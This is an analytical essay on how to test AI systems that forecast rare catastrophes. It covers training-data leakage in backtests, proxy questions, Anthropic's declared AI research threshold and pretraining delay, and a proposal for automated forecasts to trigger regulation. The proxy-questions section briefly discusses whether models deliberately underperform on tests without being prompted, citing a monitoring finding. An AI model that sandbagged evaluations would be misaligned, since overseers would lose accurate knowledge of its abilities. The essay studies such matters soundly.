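Language models also retain outcomes from their training data, and instructing them to ignore those outcomes doesn't work reliably. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only what people knew before January 2023. The models still did better on questions whose answers were in their training data than on later questions, and the instruction closed only 48% of the gap. It worked worst for politics and geopolitics, where it closed a third of the gap, probably because the training data cover those events thoroughly. Reading the models' reasoning didn't expose the problem, since about 98% of the explanations contained no reference to events after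 January 2023. Models trained to reason at length made slightly fewer such references but had larger gaps.

Some of the remaining gap may exist because models know more about the period around the end of their training data, which legitimately helps them forecast events soon afterward. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) examined the usual check for leakage, which compares a model's accuracy before and after the date its training data end. Its tests of five leading models used only questions that resolved after that date, so no model could have remembered an answer. Four of the five still showed apparent leakage, because they did better on the older questions.

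Similar scores on questions from before and after a model's training data ended are weak evidence against leakage, where the model has seen the answers in its training data. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't reveal the amount of leakage, however many questions a tester uses. This limit applies to *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026), which found that four Claude models scored about the same on prediction-market questions from the two periods.

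Their work also explains why leakage is especially harmful in backtests of surprising events. Suppose a forecaster with no knowledge of the outcome would have given NotPetya a 5% chance, for a Brier score of about 0.90. If a faint memory of the event moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 52.5%, the score falls to 0.23, which is three quarters of the possible improvement. If the worm had never appeared, the forecast without leakage would have scored 0.0025, and leakage could hardly have improved it. An average like Alur and colleagues' can be reassuring about ordinary questions even when leakage badly distorts the scores for the few shocks in the same backtest.

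Backtests are still usable with a clean point of comparison. A tester can look for a sudden drop in accuracy where the training data end, or compare the model with another whose training data can't include the outcomes. When Zhang and Stadie planted leaks in test models, both methods detected them. But there have been a few dozen historical shocks at most, far fewer than the 228 to 325 cases needed to tell 1% from 3%.

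### Proxy questions

Another approach is to forecast proxy questions, which resolve soon and provide evidence about the catastrophe. Their outcomes can show whether the catastrophe is becoming more likely, and the accuracy of the forecasts can show whether the forecaster understands the subject.

In 2026, a researcher at FutureSearch tested whether AI could write such questions. He started with twelve broad ones about AI strategy, such as whether AI would lead to extreme concentration of power. Language models broke these into narrower questions and then into ones that somebody could eventually check. He chose the best three for each broad question and had Claude Opus write ten research questions for each of these 36. For the five most interesting, Claude also did the research and gave a forecast.

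Some of the proxies were good. One proxy for whether countries would manage to monitor dangerous AI was whether, by the end of 2027, the United States and China would set up a joint group to verify AI safety commitments. Another, for whether AI propaganda would be unusually effective, was whether a top peer-reviewed study would show by 2029 that interactive AI changes political beliefs more durably than static media.

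Other questions needed fixing because the models often asked about outdated AI systems or benchmarks that AI had already solved, and chose dates too early for anything interesting to happen. Some questions had needless restrictions, such as counting a result only if it came from a major AI company or the researchers who wrote one particular paper.

A proxy is more useful the more its outcome should change the main forecast. Suppose there is a 10% chance of effective international monitoring by 2035. If monitoring is coming, the joint group has a 50% chance of appearing by 2027, and otherwise it has a 10% chance. The overall chance of the group is then 14%. If it appears, the chance of monitoring rises from 10% to 36%, and if it doesn't, the chance falls to 6%. By contrast, a question about whether AI will get 95% on an old benchmark is almost sure to resolve "yes" whether or not monitoring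 is coming, so a "yes" would leave the forecast at about 10%.

The researcher gave the system 9 out of 10 for identifying important questions but 6.5 each for finding proxies and for forecasting from the evidence. On this scale, 5 means that a capability needs a lot of extra engineering and 10 means that it is ready to use. The scores are his impressions of his own prototype and don't measure accuracy. One example of the weaker forecasting concerned whether a leading Western company would confirm by the end of 2027 that a model had deliberately underperformed on tests without being prompted to. Claude relied heavily on the UK AI Security Institute's finding of no such case in about 3,000 records of model behavior. If the records are independent, this finding makes a rate above 0.1% unlikely in the models the institute studied, but it is weak evidence about models trained two years later.

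Software can now produce enough proxy questions for proper scoring. To get the 1,499 questions mentioned earlier, Bosse and colleagues generated 14,073 and discarded the rest as vague, trivial, duplicated or hard to check. A human expert reviewed 100 of the remaining questions and judged that 3 had no valid answer. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions have no valid answer, compared with about 8% on Metaculus.

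The software also resolves the questions, but it gets about 5% of them wrong. This matters little for most questions, but it could ruin a test of small probabilities. If the software wrongly recorded 2% of non-events as having happened, events with a true chance of 1% would seem to happen about 3% of the time. People would have to check every "yes", which takes an average of 13 minutes per question.

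Near misses provide larger samples. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs for break-ins. That would have been more than enough to distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 per run from 3 in 10,000 if the runs had been independent, but they were not.

A forecaster could predict every near miss correctly and still be wrong about catastrophes. Forecasting catastrophes also requires estimating how often a near miss becomes one, and predicting near misses doesn't test that estimate.

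### Forecasts over ten years or more

A regulator considering a risk in the 2030s would also want to know how quickly accuracy declines as forecasts look further ahead. The best evidence comes from human forecasters. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which would change their borders over the following 5, 10 and 25 years.

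Specialists on nuclear proliferation forecast it better than other experts did, but specialists on borders had no such advantage. Expertise didn't help with short-term forecasts about borders, and accuracy on that topic also fell faster as the forecast period grew longer. This suggests an easy test for an AI forecaster. If it can't beat a well-informed generalist on AI questions that resolve within a year, there is little reason to trust its forecasts for 2036.

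The study provides only modest support for this. Tetlock and colleagues list its weaknesses, including small samples, poor measures of expertise and a rushed schedule. They also deliberately chose things that change slowly, whereas AI changes quickly. Even 25 years of results can depend heavily on a single event. When they rescored the forecasts as though Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, the experts' advantage grew, but it disappeared when they assumed there had been a nuclear war.

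Older predictions offer limited help in judging new ones. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes a search for studies that had systematically scored large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Many old forecasts were too vague to score, and others became impossible to check because nobody still measured the relevant quantity reliably. A forecast about an AI benchmark could easily become impossible to check for the same reason, since researchers stop using benchmarks once models solve them.

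AI forecasters have no long track record. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the ideal test would use an AI with no knowledge of modern events. Researchers have started to build such models. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one trained only on text from before that year. It assigns lower probability to descriptions of later events than to descriptions of earlier ones, whereas a modern model of similar size does not. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, and also lists a family with a separate model for each year from 1999 to 2024. A tester could ask the 1999 model about the next 25 years without leakage from its training data.

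These models are far too small to forecast as well as current AI systems. If the 1913 model failed to expect a world war, we would learn very little about how well the best AI systems can foresee events in 2040. The models may be more useful for testing whether accuracy falls with time at the same rate in AI systems as in people.

Regulators can already check whether a long-range forecast is consistent with a short-range one, because risk accumulates in a predictable way. If the risk is 1% a year and the years are independent, the risk over 25 years is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%. Over a century it is 63%. People tend to underestimate how fast risk adds up, and some give nearly the same answer for 5 years as for 25. An AI forecaster that gives 1% for next year and 5% for the next 25 years should be able to explain why the annual risk will fall so steeply.

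### Responses to new evidence

A forecast of an unprecedented event should also change by the right amount when something relevant happens. In the example of the US–China group, the forecaster expected to move from 10% to 36% if the group appeared and to 6% if it didn't. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, these must average to the original forecast:

0.14 × 36% + 0.86 × 6% ≈ 10%.

If both possible updates were upward, the forecaster should have given a higher probability in the first place.

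A tester can check this sum immediately and the forecaster's behavior later. If the group appears and the forecast rises only to 12%, either the earlier answer was wrong or the forecaster isn't using the news properly, unless something else happened in the meantime.

Passing the sum check alone is weak evidence of skill. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes, because its answer never changes with new information. Paleka and colleagues included the check among their ten rules, and o1-mini failed it almost half the time. The size of failures, measured by the guaranteed profit from betting against the forecasts, had a correlation of 0.20 with Brier scores on one set of questions and −0.11 on the other.

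A better test would also include irrelevant evidence. News of a record AI training run should raise the forecast of a dangerous capability but hardly affect the forecast of whether Congress passes a particular law. The AI forecasters that raised every AI-related estimate when told to assume fast progress would probably fail this test.

A forecaster who updates correctly on news may still have started from the wrong probability. If a piece of news doubles the odds of a catastrophe, a forecaster at 1% should move to about 2%, and one at 3% to almost 6%. Both updates would be correct, but the forecasts would still differ by a factor of about three.

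### Which tests to combine

The strongest reason to trust a forecast that nobody can score would be its links to many forecasts that people can score. The forecaster would split the catastrophe into stages, such as a theft of model weights followed by an attack. It would forecast hundreds of proxy questions about the early stages before the outcomes existed, so it could not have seen the answers. It would also state in advance how the main outcomes would change its forecast of the catastrophe, so a tester could check both the arithmetic and the later updates. Backtests are less convincing but quick, so builders can use them to reject bad designs before spending a year on live questions.

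These tests work better together than separately. A forecaster with an excellent live record on thefts could still give a number for the catastrophe that is unrelated to its other forecasts, and checking it against the consistency rules would reveal this. The live record is needed too, because forecasts can be consistent with each other and all be wrong, and comparing them with outcomes would show the errors, at least for the early stages.

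But two forecasters could pass every test and still disagree about the catastrophe. Suppose both correctly put the chance that a leading model's weights are stolen at 20%, and both respond sensibly to news. One thinks 5% of such thefts would lead to a billion-dollar attack, and the other thinks 15% would. Their forecasts for the catastrophe are then 1% and 3%, on opposite sides of the 2% threshold for acting. A regulator is supposed to prevent the first theft, but it would take about 43 to 59 independent thefts to favor one estimate over the other at odds of 20 to 1.

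## Anthropic's AI research threshold and the forecasts around it

On November 10, 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met one of its own capability thresholds. The threshold concerns how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic hadn't found that any current model met it, and made the decision "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes this wording and compares it with two earlier versions of the filing. (The article's second listed author is a bot, but Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relays a report by Gizmodo, describes the same change between the last two versions.)

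Companies rarely say publicly that a forecast determined a threshold. The forecast here, though, seems to have been Anthropic's own rather than AI-generated.

### Two ways to meet the threshold

Under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company meets the research threshold if a single model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in its models' rate of improvement, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have at the baseline pace.

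For the baseline, Anthropic considers both the pace it would expect if AI contributed little to research and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. AI, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and it must seem likely that progress would speed up further if the trend continued.

Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't count as doubling the pace of progress, and the two can differ greatly. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the company's best internal model told the evaluator METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Over roughly the same period, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models rose only 1.9 times as fast as before.

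It makes sense to let the company act on expectations because test results show an acceleration late. Suppose a company's models normally gain one point a month on an index, and each score is typically off by two points. If AI doubles the pace, scores will be one point above the old trend after a month, which looks like noise. After four months they will be four points above it, and the company can be fairly sure that something has changed. If researchers finish the work behind each model three months before testing it, the company learns of the doubling seven months after it began.

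Anthropic warned investors in the first version of the filing, on October 26, that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2, it added that such a delay had happened before.

### How close the company already was

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. But its August risk report estimated that the company's progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR read an unredacted version of that report and calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its AI research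 threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that it had not.

METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its overall best guess was that the pace of progress had about doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

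If the errors in the 1.9 estimate follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2, so the test results couldn't establish whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. But it was easy to expect that it soon would, since the pace needed to rise by only 5% and METR had seen no significant bottlenecks. One METR researcher, Ajeya Cotra, thought the company had already crossed it. Anthropic's determination is therefore poor evidence that companies can forecast AI progress far ahead.

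Most earlier forecasters had expected a much smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These forecasts underestimated AI progress, as most human forecasts have. A company that had relied on them would have planned on reaching the threshold years later than it did.

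### Who produced the expectation

Anthropic wrote that it "made a determination", and no public document attributes the underlying forecast to an AI system. Claude may have helped with the analysis, as it does with much of the company's research, but that is a guess. Anthropic also hasn't said which future models it had in mind, how much it expects progress to speed up, or when.

METR says it saw material that it could not publish, including forecasts of how future models would score. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, accepted that this makes METR's conclusions harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development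 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but withholding the forecasts leaves outsiders unable to judge how carefully they were made.

The choice of document may also have affected the timing. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the same amendment set a price range of $70 to $78 a share, for an offering of up to $64.4 billion. Investors can sue over risks that a company leaves out of its prospectus, so Anthropic had a reason to declare the threshold met as soon as this seemed likely. The day before, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that made no such declaration and concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The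 two statements are compatible because the assessment is about a single model, while the declaration is about where the company's research is heading.

### What the determination changes

Under its policy, Anthropic plans several safeguards for a company at this threshold. It will record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for security threats and suspicious behavior by staff or AI systems. It will pursue ambitious security research and systematically test whether its models are safe, partly by examining their internal workings. It also wants its own testers to become better at bypassing its models' safeguards than all the outside participants in its bug-bounty programs combined.

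None of this takes effect automatically. Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications". The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company was already considering an update to keep people in control of developing its most advanced models.

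This makes it easier for a company to declare a threshold met on the basis of a forecast. If meeting the threshold meant halting all training, a false alarm would set the company back badly, and it would have a strong reason to wait for test results. A regulator that wants early declarations therefore has to consider how much they will burden the companies that make them.

### A 78% forecast of an announcement

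FutureSearch's AI forecaster estimated a 78% chance that Anthropic will make a formal public determination equivalent to AI Safety Level 4, a higher tier of safeguards under its older policy, before May 21, 2027. The question resolves "yes" if Anthropic formally states that a model has crossed a next-tier threshold in AI research, cyberattacks, or chemical and biological weapons, or if it activates equivalent safeguards.

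The forecasting system did not count the November filing because Anthropic had declared the threshold met for the company as a whole and hadn't named a model. A "yes" was therefore most likely to come from an announcement of new safeguards. Anthropic's published plans include comprehensive monitoring by January 1, 2027, and a framework on the pace of AI development by January 15. Its policy calls for a risk report every three to six months, and since the last one came out in August, the next is due by about February. Anthropic could easily announce the safeguards in that report.

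The system gave a lower probability to a particular model crossing a threshold. It noted that Mythos 5.2 still makes errors of scientific judgment that keep it below the higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and that it cannot carry out new kinds of cyberattack by itself. Anthropic has also started to assess AI research at the level of the company, so it may never name a model that crossed the AI research threshold.

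The main argument for "no" is that Anthropic might describe new safeguards as policy updates or as work toward its goals, and never state that it has activated a higher tier. As a public company, it might also be more careful about formal declarations. It could also delay the risk report or rename its tiers.

The explanation gives no probability for any of these routes. Suppose there is a 70% chance that Anthropic announces safeguards that count, and an independent 25% chance that it declares that a model has crossed a threshold. The chance of at least one is

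1 − (0.30 × 0.75) = 77.5%,

which is about what the system gave. If whoever resolves the question insists on an explicit statement that the company has activated next-tier safeguards, the 70% might fall to 30%. The total would then be 1 − (0.70 × 0.75), or 47.5%. If that person is lenient and accepts the November filing, the answer is already "yes". The probability can therefore be anything from under 50% to 100%, depending on how strictly someone reads two sentences, although Anthropic's models are the same in every case.

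The system also seems to have missed an earlier occasion for an announcement. On November 5, McCandlish promised a report within weeks on the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, including where the company stands relative to its policy. FutureSearch's explanation mentions only the regular risk reports. A report devoted to this threshold is a better opportunity for a formal statement than those are, so taking it into account would probably have raised the forecast.

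### Forecasting an announcement or a capability

A regulator can't convert the 78% into the chance that AI will have a given ability by May. Let *c* be the chance that Anthropic's models reach the ability by then, *a* the chance of an announcement if they do, and *f* the chance of one if they don't. The chance of an announcement is

*c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *f*.

If *a* is 80% and *f* is 30%, a 78% chance of an announcement implies a 96% chance that the ability exists. If *a* is 85% and *f* is 60%, it implies a 72% chance. A company that declares thresholds met on the basis of expectations will have a high *f*, because it intends to make some announcements before the ability exists. Announcements from more cautious companies are therefore weaker evidence of what their current models can do.

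Announcements can also come late. If Anthropic crossed the threshold by mid-July, as METR thinks plausible, a perfect forecast of the announcement date would have given a date almost four months after the crossing.

A forecast of the announcement could help an official who has to hire reviewers before the next risk report, or a rival deciding when to publish its own assessment. A safety institute worried about the ability itself should ask about something an outsider measures, such as whether METR will estimate by May that Anthropic's progress is at least 2.5 times the old rate. It could separately ask whether the monitoring due on January 1 is in place. Both answers would depend less on the company's wording, though METR would again need access to the company's data.

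### A six-week delay that postpones danger by two or three days

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the announcement as the second part of an argument that Amodei began in September, when he called for slower AI development. In the key passage, reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei wrote that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably behaves as its developers intend. He added that no incident had prompted the delay.

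The dates suggest that the threshold determination did not cause the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in the first version of its filing, on October 26, two weeks before it declared the threshold met. The same expectations about future models may have led to both decisions.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect of the delay with a model built by people at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The model simulates AI research and is not a language model. In the simulation, researchers and AI systems use computing power to run experiments, which lead to better training methods. Better methods and more computing power produce more capable AI systems, which take over more of the research. The group chose the equations and gave ranges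 for uncertain inputs, such as how quickly new ideas become harder to find. It then compares many simulated futures with and without a policy, drawing different inputs each time, as SaferAI did for cyberattacks.

| Measure | Median delay in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for capabilities research | About 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
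| The same with a wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei wants a law requiring the longer wait. The estimates for both waits assume that companies follow the rule for as long as AI is speeding up its own development.

The simulation implies that Anthropic makes up 93% to 95% of the six weeks lost. This is plausible because only pretraining stops. Researchers continue their experiments, so a model that starts training in January can use better methods than one that started in November. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model, keeping the newest AI out of capabilities research each time.

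Lifland thinks the estimate of 2–3 days is slightly too low. It also covers only the pretraining delay. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, notes that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would slow it further.

This is a causal forecast. A simulation can change the training date while holding everything else fixed, so it avoids the confounding in the AI forecast about a pause by Congress. However, its answer depends entirely on its equations. Lifland stresses that the estimates for the longer waiting period are medians of wide distributions, and gives no range for the 2–3 days.

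Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with the estimate of 2–3 days, because a delay can erase much of a company's lead while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives, especially if its rivals carry on.

Days of postponement are also a poor measure of a delay intended to improve security. Suppose six weeks of extra work reduces the chance that thieves steal the next model from 5% to 4%, and a theft would cause $20 billion of damage. The work then prevents $200 million of expected damage, even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day. A regulator comparing policies would also need an estimate of this benefit, which the AI Futures Project's figure doesn't include.

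Outsiders can't confirm the delay. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin, and the company decides when its security is good enough. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, which is some reason to believe the company did move the date.

### What safety frameworks and the EU Code ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and on forecasts combined across companies. They must justify the estimates and describe their assumptions and uncertainties.

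Signing the Code is voluntary, and the Code doesn't specify whether people or AI systems should make the forecasts. A company could use an AI forecaster if it could justify the result. FutureSearch's four paragraphs of reasons would provide part of that justification, but an official would also want a probability for each route to the next tier.

Signatories have to give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to their frameworks, while the public may get only a summary. The office could therefore compare a company's timeline with what happened later, even when outside researchers can't. The Code doesn't explicitly call for this comparison, and the results would accumulate slowly. The Code names four main risks, so a company that updates its estimates once a year produces about four forecasts a year. That is far too few to measure a forecaster's skill, although it could reveal a gross error,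 such as expecting to reach a risk tier in 2031 and reaching it in 2027.

Company frameworks have mostly required less specific forecasts. In the 2023 version of its framework, OpenAI said it would forecast how risks develop so that it had time to prepare safeguards. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy called for informal forecasts of whether further training would improve a model's test results before the next round of tests. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds to warn it when a model could reach a dangerous level before the next evaluation. None of these provisions requires a published date or probability. California's Senate Bill 53 doesn't require developers to estimate when they will reach their thresholds either.

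Setting an alert threshold still requires a forecast of how much scores will rise between evaluations. Suppose a score of 60 on some test marks a dangerous ability, and a company expects scores to rise by at most 15 points between evaluations. It should set the alert at 45. If AI then doubles the pace of progress, scores could rise by 30 points between evaluations, and a model that scored 44 could reach 74 before anyone tested it again. The company would have to lower the alert to 30 or test twice as often. Anthropic's estimate of how much AI is speeding up its progress therefore matters for its other thresholds, including those for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

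### Whether anyone relies on AI-generated forecasts

No AI company or government safety institute appears to have publicly documented relying on an AI-generated forecast to decide on a threshold, a release or a safeguard. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have used human forecasters. Anthropic based its determination on its own expectations, METR's estimates came from its researchers' judgment of the data, and people built the simulation behind the 2–3 day figure. FutureSearch's 78% forecast about Anthropic was AI-generated, but there is no sign that Anthropic or any regulator has acted on it.

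Some people at these companies probably use AI-generated forecasts privately, since anyone there can ask a model for a probability in a few minutes and few would mention it in a public report. Anthropic also redacts its forecasts of future models, so outsiders might not find out even if an AI system had produced them. To document its reliance on an AI-generated forecast, a company would have to name the system, publish the question and the forecast, and explain what it would have done if the forecast had been different.

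## A proposal to let automated forecasts trigger regulation

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) argues that a government should pause AI development when AI forecasters estimate an unacceptably high risk of disaster. The June 2026 proposal, by the economist Jason Abaluck, would give AI-generated forecasts a much larger role than any company or government has given them so far.

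A government agency, or a contractor working for it, would build several forecasting systems, which Abaluck calls evaluators, on top of leading AI models. The evaluators would have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. Each evaluator would separately forecast the probability of particular disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if a company continued with its plans. The agency would combine the forecasts into one number using a rule chosen in advance. If that number passed a threshold, the company would have to stop developing its most advanced models while people carried out an extensive audit. It could start again once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period.

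### One question in full

Abaluck wants every forecast to be as precise as a prediction market contract and gives this example. Suppose that before June 1, 2028, OpenAI makes GPT-7 generally available to developers without extra protections against biological misuse, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or checking who is asking. What is the probability that by June 1, 2029, an AI-assisted biological incident anywhere in the world kills at least a million people, with access to GPT-7 as a necessary or substantial cause?

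This is much clearer than asking whether GPT-7 is dangerous, but it still has gaps. The forecast would cover about 17 months of use if OpenAI released the model in January 2028, but only 12 if it released it on May 31. Counting a year from the release would fix that.

Confounding is harder to fix. OpenAI is most likely to skip the protections if its own tests show that GPT-7 gives little help with biology. So an accurate forecast could be very low, even if releasing a dangerous GPT-7 without protections would be a serious mistake. Access to company records would reduce this problem, because evaluators that had read the test results wouldn't need to infer them from OpenAI's decision.

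Abaluck accepts that causal forecasts would be more useful in principle. But they depend heavily on the details of each policy, so the proposal uses conditional forecasts to show that some action is needed and lets the regulator choose which. This is reasonable when the conditional forecast is high, but if confounding makes the forecast too low, it won't prompt anyone to investigate further.

### Acting before a capability appears

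Existing safety frameworks mostly tie protections to capability thresholds, which Transformer calls if-then commitments. Abaluck objects to waiting for a model to reach the threshold because the capabilities that people test may be poor indicators of danger, and because the model may first pass a dangerous point in some ability that nobody was measuring. The declaration that a threshold has been met may also come late. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its research threshold about four months before declaring it met. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, adds that checking afterward is useless if a disaster is irreversible.

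If-then commitments already exist, while Abaluck's scheme would need new laws, secure computers and a long period of testing before it could start. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares if-then commitments to a product that a company releases in rough form and keeps improving. He thinks rigorous research on AI risk could easily take decades to mature. People can also repeat a capability test to check its result, but they can't rerun a year to check a forecast about it. A regulator could use both kinds of trigger and act on whichever warning came first, but each additional trigger brings more false alarms.

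### What the evaluators would have to show first

Abaluck wants the evaluators to pass several tests before any forecast has legal consequences. With inside information, they should beat public forecasts of quantities and events such as model release dates, the scores of unreleased models and company valuations. They should also forecast events closer to a catastrophe, including biosecurity failures short of a disaster and how well models persuade people to buy a product or exercise that day. Another test could be forecasting how much later models would speed up the training of larger neural networks. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview made the training of a small network about 52 times as fast, compared with 4 times for a skilled human. The evaluators should do better than superforecasters or prediction markets on all these questions.

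Some of these tests are too easy. An evaluator that can read OpenAI's release calendar will beat the public at predicting release dates even if it isn't a good forecaster. The agency would have to give a few superforecasters the same records to separate skill from access. Even then, it would have tested the evaluators only on model scores and near misses, and would still have to trust their estimates of how likely a near miss is to become an event that kills a million people.

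The proposal states that proven human forecasters outperform the best models. Abaluck supports this with ForecastBench data, sensibly choosing each round's best model only by its results in earlier rounds so that luck doesn't inflate its score. In that analysis, the best models had improved since 2024 (p = 0.013) and were about level with the median member of the public. But the statement predates the contest results of July to September 2026, in which the best AI systems roughly matched top human forecasters. Abaluck recommends adding superforecasters' predictions until AI reaches parity, and these results weaken the case for doing so on ordinary questions. However, no contest has tested how well an AI forecaster uses confidential company records.

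### Why most alarms would be false

If dangerous months are rare, even a good system will mostly raise false alarms. For example, if continuing development would lead to a disaster in 1 month out of 100, and the system flags 90% of the dangerous months and 5% of the safe ones, about 85% of its alarms will be false.

| Out of 10,000 months | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
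| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct. An alarm occurs every 17 months on average, but a correct one occurs about every nine years.

These alarms could still justify a pause. Suppose a pause costs $10 billion and would prevent half of the loss. The risk after an alarm is 15.4%, so by the earlier rule for comparing costs and losses, pausing is worth it if the disaster would cost more than $130 billion ($10 billion divided by 0.154 × 0.5). In a month without an alarm, the risk is about 0.1%, and the disaster would have to cost more than about $19 trillion. If the cost would fall between those two figures, the regulator should pause after an alarm and otherwise let development continue. For example, if the regulator values a life at $10 million, a million deaths cost $10 trillion, which is within that range.

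Without the system, the regulator would face a 1% risk every month, so it would have to pause all the time for disasters above $2 trillion and would never pause for smaller ones. For the million-death disaster, then, the system mainly helps by showing when a pause is unnecessary.

If false alarms were more common, a disaster would have to be larger to justify a pause. *Dark Speculation* (2025) defines a "red line event" as one whose expected cost would lead a regulator to ban or delay AI, and considers what happens if the regulator greatly overestimates that cost. If such overestimates led the system to flag 20% of safe months instead of 5%, only about 4% of alarms would be correct, and a $10 billion pause would be worthwhile only for disasters costing more than $460 billion.

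The rule for combining forecasts could easily have this effect. Abaluck suggests that the headline number might be the highest of the risks. If the evaluators track ten risks, and each one independently causes a false alarm in 5% of safe months, there will be at least one false alarm in about 40% of safe months.

Requiring two evaluators to agree would help if their errors were unrelated. They would then both flag 81 of the 100 dangerous months and only about 25 of the 9,900 safe ones, so 77% of alarms would be correct. However, the system would miss 19 dangerous months instead of 10. The evaluators would also read the same records and might run on similar models. As the simulated panels of cybersecurity experts showed, several such forecasters can provide little more information than one.

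### A pause removes the evidence

A regulator would have trouble finding out how often its alarms were false. Suppose the evaluators give a 5% probability on the GPT-7 question and the regulator blocks the release. The question is conditional on the release, so nobody can check the 5%. If they give 0.1%, the release goes ahead and the forecast can be scored later. Only forecasts too low to cause a pause would be scored. An evaluator could therefore exaggerate every serious risk tenfold without hurting its score, as long as the exaggeration always led to a pause.

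Plain forecasts can also make themselves wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak is above 50%. In the paper's simplified version, the outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it. A forecast of 90% leads to distancing and no outbreak, and a forecast of 10% leads to an outbreak, so no single probability can be correct. But a forecaster can correctly predict that there will be an outbreak if the government does not impose distancing and no outbreak if it does.

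Abaluck's evaluators would make conditional forecasts, which avoids this problem as long as the forecasts affect the outcome only through the regulator's decision. A published alarm might also lead a company to check its customers more carefully or a hospital to stock up on medicines. Abaluck would welcome such reactions because they reduce the risk, but they would also make the alarm look false afterward.

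Boeken and colleagues also prove that ordinary scoring rules generally fail to reward correct forecasts when the forecasts influence events, even if the forecasts are conditional. This result matters for AI forecasters as well as human ones, because developers train AI forecasters on scores and select the ones that score best.

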